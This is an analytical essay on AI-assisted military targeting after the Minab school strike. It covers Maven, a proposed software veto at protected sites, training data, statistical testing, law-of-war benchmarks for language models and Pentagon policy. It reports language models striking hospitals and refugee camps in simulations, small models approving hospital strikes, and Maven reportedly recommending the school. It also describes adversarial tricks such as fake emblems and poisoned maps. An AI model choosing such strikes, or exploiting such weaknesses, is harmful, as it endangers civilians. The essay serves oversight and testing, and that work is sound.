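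Galliott and Scholz have a better answer on manipulated images. One research team made marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a 45-mph sign every time. That team had used images cropped perfectly by hand. Another team found that a full detector, which has to locate the sign in the scene first, still recognised it every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a trick that works at every angle, distance and light level is hard to imagine, but they call for more research. They also want governments to share the code and images openly so that researchers can find weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the technology, but enemies could study the same material.

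Adding MinAI to an existing weapon would require a new legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to examine new weapons. Galliott and Scholz argue that this review would have to cover the software's decisions as well as the weapon's technical performance. They also argue that MinAI could become a recommended standard.

MinAI was proposed partly as a reply to campaigners who want to ban AI in weapons. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) calls for a narrower measure, a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests, because a treaty could forbid software from choosing people to attack and still allow software that stops an attack a human has ordered. A more practical worry is that crews who trust the software's veto may check less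 themselves.

The veto can also fail for the same reasons as earlier checks. If the no-strike list had been loaded, the veto could have stopped the attack on the Kunduz hospital by matching its location, though probably not by detecting its emblem. In Minab, a list of schools drawn from the same false records would have left out the school that was hit.

### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly gave the Maven Smart System new functions that go back over the intelligence behind a proposed target, look for reasons to rule it out, and alert staff to errors and contradictions that people overlooked. This account comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

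Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The new functions nevertheless look for such deficiencies. A company can improve a product that worked as specified, so adding them doesn't amount to admitting fault, but staff need to know whether they can rely on Maven to find stale records. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) also relays the finding that staff had relied too much on Maven, and a feature meant to catch human mistakes could make that worse.

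Erfan gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the added functions. It is also unclear which databases they search, whether a flag stops a nomination or only warns, and who may dismiss it. Whether the functions would have helped in Minab depends on these details. If they had checked only the official target entry, they could have flagged its age but not the school. With access to the 2019 note or public maps, they might have detected the contradiction.

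Someone also has to act on the flags. Erfan reports that US Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. If that report is correct, the check should run on Maven's suggestions before a reviewer sees them.

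By November, civilian protection had become a focus of Palantir's message to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, reported no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. That result concerns older software and cannot show how the new functions perform, but it is a good reason to ask for figures on their performance.

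Hudson proposes a stop for the whole system as well as for single targets. His "civilian stop rule" would suspend a targeting system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, much as some software teams use an "error budget" to halt new releases once failures exceed an agreed level. An independent review of the data and approval process would follow, along with a public explanation of the system's role. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but Hudson points out that it contains no automatic pause. His rule would have required an early review of Maven's records after Minab. It could not have saved the children there, and during a pause staff might fall back on slower methods that use the same false data.

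### The cost of stopping too often

A false alarm can be dangerous, because a missile launcher that escapes may fire on troops or on another city. Each additional test raises the number of false alarms, and the combined check has eight. Suppose 1,000 nominations include ten protected sites, the check stops nine of them, and each test independently stops a small share of the lawful targets by mistake. Each stop takes half an hour to review.

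| Lawful targets each test stops by mistake | Lawful targets stopped by at least one test | Protected sites stopped | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76 | 9 | 43 hours |
| 3% | 214 | 9 | 112 hours |
| 5% | 333 | 9 | 171 hours |

These rates are invented, and real totals would probably be lower because one missing record can trigger several tests at once. But even at a total of 3 per cent, reviewers would release about 24 lawful targets for every protected site they saw. They might start to copy the same reason into every override, and the stop would then work no better than a warning.

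A command can reduce habitual overrides by fixing what causes the stops. If an old record holds up a nomination, a new observation solves the problem for everyone, while an override leaves it for the next reviewer. Supervisors can also track how often staff override each reason for a stop and re-examine a random sample of those overrides. If staff override "records in conflict" 95 per cent of the time, either the test or the databases need work. The screen should display "listed site at aim point" differently from a missing date, so that reviewers do not dismiss both by habit.

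Enemies can exploit predictable stops by painting emblems on depots, adding fake schools to public maps, or jamming the network so that missing data halts every attack. Keeping a recent copy of the no-strike list on each aircraft or at each headquarters makes jamming less effective, because the check can run offline until the copy expires. Someone with access to other evidence needs to investigate suspicious emblems and map entries.

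How much a delay matters depends on the target. A depot will probably still be there tomorrow, so a command loses little by waiting for a new image. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, so the command may need an authorised person on duty to examine the stop at once. Giving that person a faster connection and better sources is safer than removing the tests for urgent targets, because the Kabul team also believed it was running out of time.

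## Training data and tests for reliable deference

The stopping rules work only if the software recognises most protected sites and seldom mistakes a lawful target for one. Better training data can reduce both kinds of error, but an army can find out whether it has only by testing the software together with its databases and users.

### What the training images should contain

Military recognisers seem to have learned mainly from pictures of threats, so developers would have to collect images of protected sites on purpose.

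| Images | Why the software needs them |
|---|---|
| Red crosses, crescents and crystals on roofs, flags, vehicles and clothing | Their size, shape and angle vary |
| Logos of the aid organisations in each region | Software trained on Gaza may never have seen a charity that works only in Sudan |
| The same sites through colour, night-vision and thermal cameras | A painted emblem can disappear in a thermal image |
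| Different seasons and times of day | Snow can cover a roof, and schoolyards are empty during holidays |
| Damaged buildings and vehicles | A hospital with a collapsed wing is still protected |
| Unmarked hospitals and schools | Many have no emblem at all |
| Lawful targets that look similar, such as barracks with a sports field | Without them, the software may learn that every sports field belongs to a school |

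Each added condition multiplies the number of images needed. If developers want 50 images of each of 20 emblems and logos for every combination of three camera types, four seasons and three states of repair, they need 50 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 36,000 images for one region, before they add any unmarked sites or lawful targets.

Labels need as much care as images. If a thermal image of a hospital roof shows no cross, labellers should mark the hospital but not the cross, or the program will learn to find emblems on blank roofs. Labellers also need to know when each image was taken. The Minab building was part of a naval base in 2013 and a school a few years later, so a labeller who used today's map for a 2013 image would wrongly mark the building as a school.

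Developers should test the program on sites that appear in none of its training pictures. Otherwise it may pass the test by recognising a particular hospital's car park, then fail at a hospital it has not seen. Keeping a whole region out of the training set makes the test harder, and more useful for an army that does not know where it will fight next.

### Who could supply the images

No single organisation has all the imagery needed for training. Aid organisations have photographs of their own vehicles and clinics, mostly taken from the ground. Satellite companies have overhead images, and armed forces have drone and thermal footage, much of it secret. Armies could also film their own ambulances and field hospitals during exercises, as the Swiss military did for the ICRC's visibility tests.

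Just Security proposes that the ICRC, possibly with the UN's humanitarian office, set up a working group on training data and standards for recognising emblems and aid workers. The ICRC knows the emblems best, but it depends on the trust of every side in a war, and some fighters may object if the ICRC helps their enemy improve targeting software. Publishing a standard that lists the images a training set must contain would put that trust at less risk than giving photographs to one army.

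Sharing the images also has risks. Deleting the coordinates may not hide a clinic, because someone can match the surrounding streets to a satellite map. After the attacks on notified hospitals in Syria, many medical workers would have good reason to refuse to share images. Thermal footage can reveal how well an army's cameras work. An enemy could use the collection to design convincing fakes, or add wrongly labelled pictures to it. One compromise is to publish images of the emblems, which are no secret, and restrict access to pictures of real sites. Either way, the test images should stay secret so that developers cannot train on them.

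### Testing the recogniser alone

In the simplest test, evaluators show the software images of known sites and count how many protected sites it misses and how many lawful targets it wrongly marks as protected. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because both depend on how confident the software must be before it stops a nomination.

In this invented test, the software examines 500 protected sites and 5,000 lawful targets:

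| Confidence needed to stop | Protected sites missed | Lawful targets stopped | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 (20%) | 25 (0.5%) | 97.7% |
| 50% | 40 (8%) | 100 (2%) | 97.5% |
| 20% | 10 (2%) | 500 (10%) | 90.7% |

The setting with the highest overall accuracy misses the most hospitals and schools, because lawful targets make up most of the test. A buyer who sees only overall accuracy would choose the most dangerous setting. Testers should therefore publish both error rates, with separate figures for each emblem, sensor and region.

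Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that armed forces must train and test their systems for both kinds of error. She considers the two about equally important because the law balances military necessity against humanity. That weighting suits an autonomous weapon better than decision support, where a false alarm often causes only a delay for review and a miss can kill a ward full of patients. Bo also notes that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate and that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the software's.

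### Planting false records in the data chain

A recogniser with a perfect score would not help if the software never processed a recent image. The next test must therefore include the databases, the links between them and the rules for merging reports. Testers can copy the databases, plant errors in the copy and see what the system does. They need real buildings whose current use someone has confirmed on site.

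| Planted condition | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A school has an old military code, and a newer note in another tool calls it a school | Stop and show the conflict |
| Three reports all repeat one old observation | Count one source |
| The no-strike list has expired or is unavailable | Stop and report that nobody has checked the list |
| The aim point has moved 400 metres onto a listed hospital | Stop and show the hospital |
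| A real depot has correct and recent records | Continue |

The depot matters because a system that stopped every nomination would pass all the other tests.

In a similar academic test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 136 battlefield scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked each for a plan. It then deleted sentences from the scenarios or replaced facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 with complete information. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 per cent was contradictory. Models tended to choose one report and ignore the contradiction.

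That habit would be dangerous with a file like the one on the Minab school, in which a newer note contradicted an old label. But these scores measure tactical quality, which covers the choice of targets and forces, timing, and the safety of the model's own side. Li and colleagues do not report how many more protected sites the models attacked when the information was contradictory, which a targeting test would have to measure.

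### Adding operators and a clock

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. They warn that a model can perform acceptably in a static test and behave very differently when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. Critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

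In such a test, serving officers would work through a realistic queue of target nominations at wartime speed. Testers would hide a few protected sites among the nominations and count how many the officers approved. A second group would do the same work without the software, to show whether the software helps.

The software and the officers who review its decisions can together perform much worse than the software alone. Suppose the software blocks attacks on 900 of 1,000 protected sites. Officers wrongly override 20 per cent of those blocks, which allows attacks on 180 sites. They catch 10 of the 100 sites that the software missed, so attacks on the other 90 are also approved. The software alone misses 10 per cent of the protected sites, but the whole system approves attacks on 270, or 27 per cent.

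Hidden sites must also be rare. If one nomination in five is a school, officers soon learn to look for schools, which they may not do in real use, when the figure is one in several hundred. A realistic test takes a long time because most of the queue must be lawful targets.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office whose staff Hegseth cut, developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant. According to a Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, these tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures only speed, so the tools could have missed more or fewer clinics than the slower method.

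### How many clean trials are enough

If the software misses no protected sites in n independent trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. This is because software that misses a share p of protected sites has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a miss, and that chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss. Each trial must include a protected site, because a trial with only lawful targets can't show whether the software misses protected ones.

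The number rises if the software makes even one mistake:

| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | About 6,300 |

By the same rule, a model that made no errors in the 136 *WARBENCH* scenarios would have shown only that its failure rate on similar scenarios was probably below 2.2 per cent.

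Independent test cases are hard to get. If testers use 30 pictures of each of 100 hospitals, they have 3,000 images. But if the software either recognises a hospital in all its pictures or misses it in all of them, the test amounts to 100 trials, and a result with no misses only puts the miss rate below about 3 per cent. Video is worse, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

A large test can also include very few trials in some conditions. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials use a thermal camera at night, a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate in those conditions is below about 10 per cent, and those may be the conditions in which the army plans to use the software.

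A pass is less convincing after repeated attempts. Suppose ten successive versions of a model each miss 1 site in 1,000. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a fresh set of 3,000 trials without a mistake, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testers should report every attempt and run a new test whenever the model changes.

The 3/n rule applies only to sites like those in the test, and battlefields change. Buildings burn, charities arrive with new logos, families move into warehouses, and the enemy changes its camouflage. No number of trials solves this problem, and Bo stresses that an accuracy rate from one sample may be a poor guide to how a model works in new circumstances. An army can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of nominations throughout a campaign, including those the software let through, but it would still learn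 about some failures only after an attack.

### What language models know and what they do

Language models now summarise intelligence and help prioritise targets, and researchers have begun to test how well they follow the law of armed conflict. The easiest test is to ask directly for something illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts seeking help with violations, such as attacks on civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent.

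*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions based on US rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must choose the correct statement of the proportionality rule from three options. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. The overall score is a loose guide to performance on targeting, since some questions concern matters such as officers' financial disclosures.

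A few models refused lawful questions, apparently because of words such as "engage". Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. That is too strict for a system meant to defer at protected sites, although a model that cannot discuss hostile intent is no use to a legal adviser.

A model may know the rule and still not apply it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 30 simulations for each of three models, which played national leaders in a crisis lasting 14 turns. The models chose from 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and other plainly civilian targets.

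| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

GPT-4o took part in all three studies. It refused almost every openly illegal request and answered 95.4 per cent of the questions correctly, yet struck civilian targets in about a third of the simulations. No false record concealed those targets' status. As the crisis went on, the models also accepted more civilian harm, on average, per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, so a single-question test can miss behaviour that appears later.

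The setting probably encouraged violence because half of the 30 available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have made the models more aggressive. The civilian category also included a commercial airport, so the totals do not show how often a model targeted a hospital. His results are better evidence of differences between models than of what any of them would do in a real headquarters.

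*WARBENCH* comes closest of these studies to a realistic targeting problem, because its scenarios include human shields and military objectives beside protected sites. Its compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan satisfied.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
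| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations. The three smallest models, which can run on a laptop, often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. Compressing these models to run faster made them worse, cutting Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A test of the full model is therefore a poor guide to how a compressed copy in a vehicle will behave.

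Most of the models' legal violations came from failing to identify that a rule applied. Letting the models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, which is to instruct the model to list three legal constraints before recommending anything.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The judges were language models using checklists written by legal experts, and three of them were also among the models tested. In a check of 27 scenarios, five candidate judges agreed with human experts about 89 per cent of the time on average. The gap between the large and small models is far too wide for scoring errors to explain. All the models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

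### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", including armed platforms that people operate remotely. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credits its procedures with ensuring that such weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, resist enemy manipulation and let operators end an attack.

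Software that only recommends targets may not count as part of a weapon system. If Maven proposes a building and an officer then programs a missile to hit it, the directive's wording covers the missile's functions but apparently not the proposal. The line between recommendation software and weapon systems will become harder to draw as suppliers combine sensors, recommendations and weapons in one product. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

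International law leaves a similar gap. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether decision support is a means or method of warfare that states must review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. That requirement does not help if decision-support software falls outside the directive.

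On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises both faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Gallego worried that the short deadline would weaken testing. He asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations, and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for those systems' risks. Tan sees the update as a chance to tighten the directive's definitions without rewriting it.

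### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

Testing requirements depend on having people to run the tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major US weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the office had also ended all its tasks at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that supported it.

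A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It put the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, while Military Times counted 82 civilians, so the two may be counting different positions.

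GAO looked at weapons testing in general and did not examine whether anyone had tested Maven on hospitals. But a test with thousands of sites, planted database errors and serving officers needs the kind of specialised staff that the office has lost.

### Emblem tests, sign-off and disclosure

Just Security proposes that the Pentagon require emblem recognition and that the test office run pass/fail tests. To pass, a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. This is a good minimum requirement because it would force developers to include emblems in their training data. The test also needs a numerical limit on missed emblems, a separate limit on false alarms and a minimum number of trials. Otherwise, a program could pass on a handful of easy pictures or by recommending almost no strikes. Even a strict emblem test would not protect an unmarked school like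 the one in Minab.

Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to certify that testers had validated it for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area, since software that works in one war may not work in another. The certification is only as reliable as the local testing, and a commander in a hurry may sign even if that testing was inadequate.

Finally, Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, and if so which ones and when, even if the software only supported a human decision. Outsiders could then learn about failures that tests had missed. The military would first have to keep better records of which strikes used AI.

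### Whether the duty to verify includes the software

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that this duty extends to the accuracy and reliability of software that selects and filters the information behind a decision. A person who approves a target has not verified it if an opaque or poorly tested system shaped all the information they saw.

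Older practice supports her argument. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. A commander has to ask how reliable an informant is, and should ask at least as much about a program that supplies a thousand targets a day.

One objection is that the duty concerns each particular attack, and an officer with minutes to decide cannot audit a language model. This limits the argument, but the army can test the software before the war and tell officers where it fails, so that they can demand better evidence in those conditions. Earlier choices also affect which precautions are feasible. Shoker and Dorsey argue that if technology makes extra precautions possible, it can raise the standard an attacker has to meet.

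A strike that uses untested software is not necessarily illegal. If a patrol has just seen soldiers firing from a building, the target is well verified regardless of Maven's output. Auditing the software alone would not have saved the Minab school if the program had accurately displayed a false record. At Minab, the most obvious feasible precaution was to check the building itself. The duty to examine the software matters most when the software is the main reason to believe that a target is military.

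### Whether companies or states should set the limits

In February 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic turned into a public argument over who decides how armed forces may use AI. Shoker and Dorsey think the limits that companies announce are easy to meet. These limits concern extreme cases, such as weapons with no human involvement, and draw attention away from the decision-support tools that the same companies are helping to build. The companies also largely set their own safety tests, which do not cover the law of armed conflict or military decision support. Shoker and Dorsey think states should have to prove, before deploying a system, that their use of it is lawful, and that companies should supply the information needed.

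States bear the legal duty, and only they can test a system with real target databases and serving officers. But a state at war is also judging its own conduct, and in this case it has fewer testers than before. A company's refusal can be a check when no one else is willing to stop a system, but an unreliable one, because a rival may take the contract.

The June memorandum weakens that check further. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It is unclear whether insisting on a test for protected sites would count as such conduct, but the risk of losing contracts may deter suppliers from insisting.

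The work of testing is easier to divide between a company and the armed forces than the authority is. The company can measure its recogniser's miss rate and disclose what was in the training set. The armed forces have to test the data chain and the operators, because the company has neither. An outside evaluator would need access to both sets of results, including the failed attempts, to judge whether a miss rate that is low in the laboratory stays low when records are old and officers are tired.
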